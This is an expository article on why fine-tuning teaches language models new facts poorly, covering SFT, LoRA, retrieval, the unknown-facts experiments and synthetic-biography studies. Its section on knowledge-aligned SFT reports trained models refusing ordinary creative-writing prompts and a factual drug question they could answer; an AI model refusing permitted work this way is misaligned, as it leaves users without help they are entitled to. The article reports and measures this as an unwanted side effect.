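# Limits of teaching language models new facts through fine-tuning

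## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It can name Paris as the capital of France without looking anything up, because training on a very large body of text has stored that association in its internal numbers. It learns most such facts in the first and longest stage of training. People who use these models often want to add more facts afterwards, such as news since training ended, the contents of a company's manuals, or the literature of a medical specialty. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on text that contains the new facts. Experiments since 2023 have found that models learn new facts slowly this way, often lose old ones in the process, and often do better when the text is instead supplied along with the question.

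The same limits matter for safety because anyone can keep training a model whose weights are public, including to teach it facts that its developer left out on purpose. How to interpret the experiments depends a good deal on what the researchers counted as training and as knowing.

### Tokens, weights and training stages

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The probabilities come from a long calculation whose constants are called weights, or parameters, and a modern model has billions or more of them. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program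 compares the prediction with the actual next token and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made that token more likely. A model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France is therefore a tendency of its weights to give "Paris" a high probability after text such as "The capital of France is", rather than an entry in a table of facts.

Pretraining runs this procedure over trillions of tokens, and Lambert credits it with building the model's world knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities. The pretrained model is not yet much use in conversation. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that it may respond to a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by applying the same next-token objective to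 examples that pair an input with the desired output, such as a question with its answer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from scores on them.

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a pretrained model on raw text, usually from one domain, with no questions or answers attached. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* that it usually needs a much lower learning rate than the original pretraining (the learning rate scales how much each training step changes the model), because large steps can erase what the model has already learned.

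The training stages differ greatly in size. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on a selected mix of math, code and question answering, which is in effect the developer's own continued pretraining. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, taught the model to handle long documents. Post-training, which consisted of SFT and reinforcement learning, used 45 billion tokens according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The same paper reports that SmolLM3, another open model, used 8 trillion tokens for pretraining, 3.2 trillion for midtraining and 37.5 billion for post-training. In both cases, post-training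 used less than 1 percent as many tokens as pretraining.

Experiments on teaching new facts use far less data still. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 16,000 short question-and-answer pairs, half of them about facts the models did not know. At perhaps twenty tokens a pair, that is about 320,000 tokens, or one 18-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining data, although training repeats them several times.

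Further training of any kind can change all the weights or only a few. A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) changes none of the original ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe it as freezing the pretrained parameters and adding low-rank updates to some of the weight matrices. If W is one of those matrices, with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

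W + BA

in its place, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. Training touches only B and A. With d = 4,096 and r = 16 they hold about 131,000 numbers between them, against 16.8 million in W. This makes training cheaper, and it also restricts how far the model can move from where it started.

Papers use the word "fine-tuning" for different kinds of training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) use it for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on question-answer pairs. Ovadia and colleagues use it for a short run of continued pretraining on Wikipedia text, which they call unsupervised fine-tuning, and they set SFT aside because they don't consider it a real way to add knowledge. Their training on raw text somewhat improved performance on factual questions. In the SFT experiment, the model learned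 the new answers slowly and got worse at old ones as it learned them. A claim that fine-tuning does or does not teach facts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the training text looked like.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. A model can also answer from relevant text placed in its prompt, the input it responds to. Retrieval automates finding and adding that text. In the version that Ovadia and colleagues used, a separate embedding model turns each passage in a document collection into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar vectors. It turns each question into a vector too. The system ranks the passages by the dot product of their vectors with the question's vector, adds the top few passages to the question, and gives the model the longer prompt. This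 method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Ovadia and colleagues compare retrieval to giving a student the textbook only in the exam room, and fine-tuning to letting the student study it beforehand. Researchers similarly call a test open-book if the source text is in the prompt and closed-book if it is not. A closed-book test measures parametric knowledge. An open-book test measures whether the system found the right passage and whether the model could read it, so a model can do very well even if its weights contain nothing on the subject.

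Closed-book scores can overstate what a model knows when the questions are multiple choice. Ovadia and colleagues credit a model with some knowledge of a subject if it beats random guessing, but they acknowledge that a model that reasons well may do so by making educated guesses.

### Reciting a sentence and answering a question

A closed-book test can still be too easy. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and generated a short biography for each. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied at MIT, majored in communications and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The basic version of her biography gives each fact once, in that order, in six sentences.

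Suppose a model has trained on this text until it can reproduce it. Given the biography up to just before the last word of the sentence about her degree, it supplies "Communications". But it may be unable to answer "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?" Throughout training, "Communications" came at the end of a long string containing a name, a date, a town and a university, and next-token prediction rewards any association that gets the word right, including one that depends on the whole string. The question contains only the name. If the model never linked the major to the name, the fact is in the weights in some sense, but the model can't use it to answer the question. Allen-Zhu and Li got accuracy close to zero on such questions, even after SFT on questions about other people, unless the pretraining text repeated the facts in varied forms.

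Later researchers built the distinction into their tests. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, reserve the word "knowledge" for information that a model can use apart from the form in which it appeared in training, and they test only on wordings that the model has never seen used for the person being asked about. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, into the pretraining of an earlier Olmo model. After each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of various sentences. Some sentences were copied from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. Each exposure raised the probability for all three types, most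 for the copied sentences and least for the combinations, but part of each gain faded as training moved on to other text.

Even with reworded questions, researchers have to decide how many right answers make a fact known. Gekhman and colleagues use a low threshold. They ask the model each question with ten prompts, each containing a different set of worked examples, and collect its most likely answer and sixteen random samples for each prompt. They count a fact as known if even one of the 170 answers is right, which can happen by chance, and as unknown otherwise. They then grade the known facts by how reliably the model gets them right.

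*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar for knowing a fact. It tests each fact with four questions, two wordings in each direction. A model might have to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and also where Oasis played its first gig. The model knows the fact only if most of its gradable answers to each question are correct. Separately, the paper counts a fact as "encoded" if the model can supply the missing piece when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts in the test but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer straight away. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they encoded but did not directly know.

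The encoding figure is valid only if the passages don't give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to screen out guessable cases and then checked the set by hand, which probably removes most of the problem but not all of it. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, the gap is large enough to affect how we interpret other results on this subject. A wrong answer in a closed-book test is rather weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights, because the fact may be there even though this wording of the question didn't elicit it.

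### Three meanings of "hallucination"

In everyday use, a hallucination is a made-up answer. For example, a model whose training data never mentioned Anya Briar Forger outputs that she was born in Boston. This error involves no loss of knowledge, because the model never had any about her.

Most of the fine-tuning experiments use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model previously answered correctly. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of a model that learns during fine-tuning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, then gets a fact about Milan wrong. They call this factual forgetting, which is the clearer term. Measuring it requires giving the model the same test before and after training.

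Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean overconfidence. If a model has no information about a particular person, the best it can do is assign each birthplace a probability that matches how common it is among people in general. Their models instead made confident predictions about people absent from the training data, and began doing so when they started to learn facts about individuals. Overconfidence is measured from the probabilities a model assigns, so an overconfident model can still give the right answer by luck.

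A paper that reports more hallucinations after fine-tuning could mean any of these, and the remedies differ. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" would help with Anya, but it wouldn't restore what the model used to know about Milan.

### The conjecture that SFT teaches guessing

Several researchers argued that SFT should make hallucination worse before anyone had run controlled experiments. Leo Gao made an early version of the argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate human demonstrations, and SFT is a form of it. When the human has information the model lacks, a model that imitates the human's confidence has to guess the missing information and then continue as if it had seen it, with no sign in its output that it guessed.

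John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to question answering in a 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described the pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. For example, the fine-tuning data might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer, *Solo*. If the film is in the graph, the model learns to report what it knows. Otherwise, the example teaches the model to answer without knowing, and so to make things up, even though the answer in the training data is correct.

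In April 2023, Goldberg expanded on Schulman's argument. When fine-tuning trains a model on an answer it does not know, the model may memorize that question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful. It may also generalize by learning to invent answers. The people who write the examples cannot avoid such cases because they cannot see what the model knows, and Goldberg concluded that truthful models need reinforcement learning, which penalizes invented answers.

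Some readers of the essay were not persuaded. One replied that the argument assumes the graph stays fixed, whereas fine-tuning that updates all the weights should write *Solo* into the graph, just as pretraining would have done, and so would not teach the model to be dishonest. Another cited results for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, in which the SFT versions hallucinated less than both the base models and the versions further trained with reinforcement learning. A third answered that those results pooled models of different sizes, and that SFT's advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest.

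None of this settled the conjecture, which depends on whether a model trained on an unfamiliar answer learns a new fact or a habit of guessing. Nobody in the exchange had measured that, and Gekhman and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment to address the gap. The experiment also put in doubt Goldberg's view that memorizing an occasional unfamiliar pair does no harm, which had seemed the safer half of the argument.

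Anyone who wants to add knowledge to a model needs to know whether SFT encourages guessing, but also which kinds of training let the model answer reworded questions about new facts, how much text that training takes, and how much of its existing knowledge the model loses in the process.

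## Fine-tuning on unknown facts: the 2024 experiment

Gekhman and colleagues first tested which of about 82,000 facts a pretrained model, PaLM 2-S, could already state. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures with varying numbers of facts it could not state, and measured how well each copy answered questions about other things. PaLM 2-S is the middle size of a family that Google introduced in 2023, so it is old and weak by current standards. Much of the later work still builds on this experiment, and Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with the newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

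### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short-answer questions built from entries in Wikidata, a public database. The training questions covered twelve relations, such as birthplace, spouse, capital city and record label.

Each of the ten prompts for a question opened with four example questions and answers about the same relation. Before asking what kind of work Ron Konopka does, for instance, each prompt gave the occupations of four other people. The researchers call the model's most likely answer to a prompt its greedy answer, and the sixteen random ones its sampled answers. They used these answers to sort each fact into one of four categories.

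| Category | Rule | Example question | Correct answer | Answers from PaLM 2-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan with some prompts, Punta Gorda with others |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
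| Unknown | No answer of either kind is right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

About 24 percent of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23 percent MaybeKnown, 17 percent WeaklyKnown and 36 percent Unknown. The shares varied a lot by relation. More than half of the questions about which country a place is in were HighlyKnown, compared with fewer than 5 percent of those about where someone was born. Other researchers have since used the scheme, sometimes in simpler form. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), for example, merges the two middle categories into one.

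Some labels are wrong because grading required an exact match with the reference answer, so paraphrases and correct but broader place names counted as wrong. When the researchers inspected 100 rejected answers, 90 were actually wrong. More reassuringly, after fine-tuning on other facts, no version of the model got more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions right.

The researchers could have avoided the labelling problem by using invented facts, but they thought these might behave differently from real ones. For example, teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London would overwrite existing knowledge rather than add to it.

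### Changing the share of Unknown facts

Every training set had 6,142 question-answer pairs, and the share of Unknown facts ranged from zero to 100 percent. The mix of relations stayed the same. Otherwise, sets with more Unknown facts would also have had more questions about birthplaces and fewer about countries, and it would have been unclear which difference affected the results.

Training updated all the model's weights and ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By then the model answered every training question correctly, a point the researchers call convergence. They also scored the model on a separate development set after each epoch. A developer using "early stopping" would have ended the training at the epoch with the best score, usually between the fifth and the tenth.

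The test consisted of 10,481 questions on the same twelve relations. No person, place or answer in it appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. About a third of the questions were Unknown, so a model that answered all the others correctly would have scored only about 67 percent. The scores below, mostly around 40 percent, are therefore less poor than they look.

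Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, and it fell further with longer training. Each Unknown fact took the place of a Known one (a fact from any of the other three categories), so accuracy might have fallen only because the model had fewer useful examples to learn from. To check, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each mixed set and trained on the rest.

With early stopping, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference. At convergence, models trained on them did worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Long training on Known facts alone did very little damage.

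The difference arises because the model learns Unknown facts much more slowly. At the early stopping point, it answered most of the Known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The harm came as it learned more of the Unknown facts.

### The price of each new fact

To put a number on the harm, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the results from every epoch of every run:

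accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted ÷ 6,142) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted ÷ 6,142)

An example counts as fitted if the model answers that training question correctly. For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6 percent, once the model has fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones. Once it has fitted the Unknown examples too, the predicted accuracy drops by 4.15 points to about 36.4 percent. The measured accuracy for such a set was 43.0 percent at early stopping and 38.8 percent at convergence. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted drop is very close to the measured drop of 4.2 points.

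The regression has an R² of 0.86, so it accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because successive epochs of one run are nearly the same model rather than independent tests. The number of Unknown examples fitted also rises with training time, so the regression alone couldn't show which of the two lowers accuracy. The runs without Unknown examples are better evidence that the Unknown examples are responsible, because training was just as long and accuracy held up.

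The researchers also set aside seven relations that never appeared in training, such as who founded a company or wrote a book. For these relations, the regression had an intercept of 36.2, coefficients of +3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones, and an R² of 0.95. It predicts that accuracy with the half-and-half set would fall from 37.8 to 36.3 percent once the model had also fitted the Unknown examples. Across all the runs, accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these relations, compared with up to 14 on the relations used in training.

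Learning where unfamiliar towns are can make a model worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers with no basis in its knowledge, but Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of the decline to interference between similar facts.

### Training on one category at a time

In another set of runs, all 6,142 examples in each run came from a single category. A comparison run used the four categories in their natural proportions. The table gives percent accuracy at early stopping, then at convergence.

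| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

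The damage is clearest in the Unknown-only run. Before fine-tuning, the model's greedy answer to each HighlyKnown question was correct with all ten prompts. After 50 epochs on 6,142 unrelated facts, it got nearly half of them wrong. However, few developers would train only on unfamiliar facts for that long. When trained on the natural mixture, in which roughly a third of the facts were Unknown, the model lost only 2.5 points on the same questions.

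Training on HighlyKnown facts, the ones the model knows best, was safe, but training on MaybeKnown facts gave better results overall. It raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions by almost ten points compared with training on HighlyKnown facts. These questions make up about a quarter of the test, so they account for about 2.5 of the 3.1 points between the two runs.

A plausible explanation is that HighlyKnown examples leave little for training to improve. The model already answers "Ernest Holmes" whatever the prompt, so training on that answer changes hardly anything. For Toledo District, "Punta Gorda" competes with "Belmopan", and training reinforces the correct answer. The test facts were all different from the training facts, so the model must have become generally better at recalling knowledge it could only partly access. The experiment shows this improvement but doesn't establish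 what changed inside the model.

The result holds for other models. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, sorted the same kind of questions into five levels by how often a base model completed each fact correctly. They then fine-tuned five Llama models on 1,920 examples from one level at a time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 57.5 percent accuracy after training on facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, 53.9 percent after training on the best-known facts, and 45.5 percent after training on facts it had never got right. These three levels ranked in the same order for the 70-billion-parameter version.

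In the 2024 experiment, accuracy peaked at only 240 training examples at every level, so adding more examples of known facts didn't keep helping. Unknown facts did harm within a single pass through the data. The smaller Llama 3 model scored 8.9 points lower after training on 1,920 examples of unknown facts than after 240. Developers therefore can't assume that five or ten epochs is a safe limit, and have to find the stopping point by testing the model on facts it knew before fine-tuning.

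### What the accuracy figures can and can't show

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy but drew conclusions about hallucination. Their test contains some questions the base model could answer and some it could not. They reasoned that because the training data shares no facts with the test, the model will keep failing the questions it could not answer before. A fine-tuned copy that scores lower than another must therefore be failing more of the questions the base model could answer, which is factual forgetting. This seems right, since scores on Unknown questions stayed low, and the sharp drop on HighlyKnown questions shows the forgetting directly. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish between facts lost from the weights and facts the model still stores but no longer produces.

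The main experiment is much weaker evidence about guessing. Schulman's conjecture concerned a model that learns to make something up when it should admit ignorance. The models in this experiment had no practice in admitting ignorance, because every worked example and training example included an answer. The experiment therefore can't detect a change from "I don't know" to a guess, though it can detect right answers becoming wrong. If a model placed Benedict in Louisiana before fine-tuning and in Texas afterwards, both answers would be wrong and its score would not change.

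A smaller experiment in the same paper did allow the model to abstain. The researchers took the half-and-half training set and replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. At convergence, it answered 55.6 percent with the same accuracy. Between the same two points, the accuracy of the model trained on the real answers fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

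These figures somewhat overstate the abstaining model's performance because they exclude the questions it declined. It correctly answered about 36 percent of all questions at early stopping, compared with 43 percent for the model that always answered. But it also gave wrong answers to only about 22 percent of all questions, compared with 57 percent. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for medical advice, but not for a pub quiz, where wrong answers do little harm.

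The damage could have come from learning to guess or from new facts overwriting old ones. Its disappearance when the model learned to abstain fits both explanations, because replacing the answers also removed every new fact from the training data.

When the researchers say that models "struggle" to learn new facts through fine-tuning, they mean that the models learn slowly, as they explain in a footnote. By the fiftieth epoch PaLM 2-S had fitted every Unknown example, and the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained reached about 95 percent. SFT can therefore make a model produce new answers, but neither figure shows whether the model can use the facts, because both come from asking the training questions themselves. A model that has learned to answer "Where is Benedict located?" may still be unable to name a community in Hubbard County, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite a biography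 and fail a question about it.

The Unknown label also doesn't prove that a fact was missing from the weights, since Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to recall many of the facts they have stored. The model may have already stored some of the "new" facts but needed help to recall them. This is probably a smaller problem for PaLM 2-S than it would be for a frontier model today, because the same study found that increasing a model's size mainly reduces the number of facts it hasn't stored.

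### Training only on what the model knows

Based on these results, a developer can either stop fine-tuning early or remove the Unknown examples. Removing them doesn't lower accuracy, because they weren't improving it. Early stopping is harder with a mixture of many tasks, because each has a different best stopping point. Removal is more dependable, and Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 took care to match their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

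Removing examples is simple if each contains one fact. But ordinary SFT data consists of longer answers that mix familiar and unfamiliar claims, and removing every answer with an unfamiliar claim would discard most of the good material. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore edited the answers claim by claim. Their general approach, which they call knowledge-aligned SFT, is to limit training answers to claims already within the base model's knowledge.

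The main method, Recall Rewrite, uses a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to split each answer into separate claims and write five questions about every claim that requires knowledge. The base model, here the small open model Qwen 3 4B, answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

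One original answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. Qwen gave 27 percent all ten times, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The rewritten answer omits the figure to avoid training Qwen to state something it doesn't know. Across the dataset's 3,468 exchanges, the procedure removed about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals.

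The researchers compared this with three other ways of preparing the same data. FLAME replaces the answers to factual questions with the base model's own answers. Evidence Rewrite does the same, but keeps only the claims that pass a check against Wikipedia. UNIT-cut deletes claims from the original answers if the base model assigns them a low probability. Each fine-tuned model wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automated checker compared every claim with Wikipedia.

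| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME didn't help, presumably because a base model's own answers are full of mistakes. Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable biographies, but it refused to write half of those requested and gave only half as many true claims in total. Most of the refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people it declined to describe, the model with ordinary SFT was wrong more than 60 percent of the time. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the ordinary model described a Swedish singer and got one claim out of 22 right, while the Recall Rewrite model declined.

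Refusing the hard cases raises the average without improving the remaining biographies. Both models wrote biographies of 248 of the people, and in these about 49 percent of claims were true after ordinary SFT and 56 percent after Recall Rewrite. The improvement for the same people is therefore about 8 points rather than 20. UNIT-cut gained 9 points over ordinary SFT with almost no refusals and hardly any loss of true claims, so many users would probably prefer it.

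The study's most informative evidence on guessing comes from a controlled comparison of three training sets. Becker and colleagues gave each set the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary answers. The base model already knew all the claims that required knowledge in the first set, half of them in the second and none in the third. The models trained on these sets refused 214, 13 and 4 of the 500 biographies, respectively, and 51.8, 39.5 and 39.1 percent of their claims were true.

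Unlike the models in the 2024 experiment, all three of these had seen examples of refusing, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused very often. This is fairly good evidence that training on unfamiliar claims encourages guessing. When some training answers go beyond what the model knows, it sees refusals for some things it doesn't know and answers for others, so it has no consistent pattern to learn. However, the result comes from one small model and one dataset, and the three training sets also differed somewhat in how many claims their answers contained. It also doesn't show the steady decline of the 2024 regression, since a half-unknown set was about as bad as a fully unknown one.

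Recall Rewrite also taught the model some unwanted refusals. The trained model declined to describe Lovenox, a blood thinner, though the ordinary model made 21 claims about it, all correct. The trained model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. This was apparently because GPT-5-mini had put refusals to such requests in the training data. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.9 points.

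Recall Rewrite also raised the share of true claims in biographies written by the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from 37.3 to 47.3 percent. The developers' own further-trained version of the model, whose training included reinforcement learning, reached 51.8 percent, which gives some support to Goldberg's view that reinforcement learning can discourage models from inventing facts. On a broader test that included subjects without Wikipedia pages, Recall Rewrite scored higher than the developers' version, at 82.7 percent compared with 78.5.

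Preparing the data for Qwen cost about $44, or a little over a cent per example. At that rate a million examples would cost nearly $13,000, and the researchers think large developers would need a cheaper way to find out what a model knows. Knowledge-aligned SFT works by keeping new facts out of the training data, so it is no use for adding them. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or continued pretraining for that purpose.

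## How facts are stored: the synthetic biography experiments

Gekhman and colleagues had to estimate what their model knew from its answers, without seeing how often or in what wording each fact had appeared in the pretraining data. Other researchers avoid this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Because they control all the training text, they can work out what kind of text lets a model answer questions later.

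### Why the people are invented

When a model trained on internet text names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may be drawing on a biography, or it may have seen the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that deleting the question from the training data and retraining the model wouldn't show which happened, because rephrased and translated versions would remain.

An invented person appears in the training data only where researchers put them. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of their 100,000 people a unique name and a random birth date, and independently picked a birth city from 200 options, a university from 300, a major from 100 and an employer from 263. Only the work city depends on another attribute, because it is the city of the employer's headquarters. Names give no information about majors, so a model can beat chance at predicting majors only if it has learned something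 about the individual. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) relies on the same independence to rule out the possibility that its measurements reflect a general pattern linking names to attributes.

Researchers can also calculate how much information the facts contain. Picking one of 100 majors takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. The five independent attributes come to about 47 bits per person, or 4.7 million bits for the whole population. Researchers can easily set the number of exposures too. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), for example, divides its people into nine groups, whose biographies appear once, twice, four times and so on up to 256 times.

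### Storing a fact and extracting it

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a 124-million-parameter model, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in half of the population and tested it on the same six questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but not on any questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only exact answers as correct.

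With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly, although it had learned to predict the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99 percent of the time. Birth dates raised the overall score, since the model got 33 percent of them right, probably because the date always came straight after the name. It averaged about 5 percent on the other five attributes. On one of those, the work city, always answering "New York" would score 13.7 percent.

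The researchers then kept the model and the training settings the same and changed the biographies.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each in a random order | 70% |
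| Five with different wording, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, and doing both almost solved the problem. Adding French translations also raised accuracy, to about 40 percent. Repeating the same text did not replace variety. The model with one biography per person failed even though it had trained on each biography 540 times, and a model with 682 million parameters failed after 1,350 times.

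### Where the fact sits

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token. They froze the pretrained model, gave it a biography, and took the last layer's hidden state just before each of the six attributes. At each of these points, a probe tried to predict all six attributes, including those still to come. (They also allowed a small adjustment to the model's input layer, to adapt it to the new task.)

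At the first of these points, the model has processed little more than "Anya Briar Forger was born on". If a probe can already predict that she works for Meta, the model must have linked her employer to her name. With one biography per person, the probe's accuracy on employers stayed around 2 percent, close to chance, until the token just before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100 percent. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, it was almost 100 percent for all six attributes from the start.

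The model trained on single biographies had therefore linked the employer to the details before it, such as the birth date and the university. Shuffling the sentences prevents this because the employer sometimes comes first, so the model has to predict it from the name alone.

In another dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences in pairs, so that the university always came before the major, the birth date before the birth city, and the employer before the work city. The probe predicted the second item of a pair much better once the first had appeared in the biography. The model had partly tied the major to the university rather than to the person, even though majors and universities were statistically unrelated across the population.

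A second kind of probe tested the link to the name more directly by giving the model only a name. The probe's accuracy closely tracked how well the fine-tuned model answered questions.

This explains why later training on questions doesn't fix a badly stored fact. Questions about half the people can teach a model to report what its weights associate with a name. For everyone else, the weights associate almost nothing with the name alone, and the fine-tuning data contains no text about them that could create the link. When Allen-Zhu and Li updated all the weights, the model learned to answer nearly every question in the fine-tuning set but still failed on questions about the other people. Fine-tuning hadn't simply erased the biographies, because LoRA, which freezes the original weights, improved accuracy only slightly.

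A model can store a fact well and still be unable to use it in some ways. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could not identify a person from their attributes unless the training text also gave the attributes before the name. Models that could state everyone's birth month perfectly could not learn from 25,000 examples to say whether the month was even or odd unless they wrote down the month first.

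### Learning from other people's biographies

Rewording every fact would take a lot of work, and it isn't always necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, while the original people kept one each. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the added group. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. They compare the added people to celebrities, whom the internet describes in many different ways. Adding ordinary English text did not have the same effect, so varied examples seem to help only when their form is close to that of the facts being taught.

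Putting the questions into pretraining also worked. A model pretrained on one biography of each person, along with questions about half of the people, correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half. But questions made up 80 percent of the training entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining data. The model seemed to learn the first half's facts from the questions and only later connect them to the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying for the test. They still recommend adding more question-and-answer data to pretraining, along with reworded versions of important but rare facts. Other researchers have since used rewording to teach models the contents of real documents.

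Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found a similar transfer in models that had already been through ordinary pretraining. Most of their analysis uses Pythia-410M, a small open model. They trained one copy on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, written as plain statements, and another on the same facts in five forms, including a question, a line of dialogue and an instruction. They then trained both copies identically on the capitals of 1,000 more countries, all given as statements.

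Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly for the new countries. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen in this training, the copy trained only on statements scored 0 percent and the other scored 97.7 percent. Earlier practice with the wrong capitals still raised the score to 63.9 percent, and practice with currencies raised it to 90 percent. The copies had therefore carried over a way of responding to a request, whatever facts they had practiced on.

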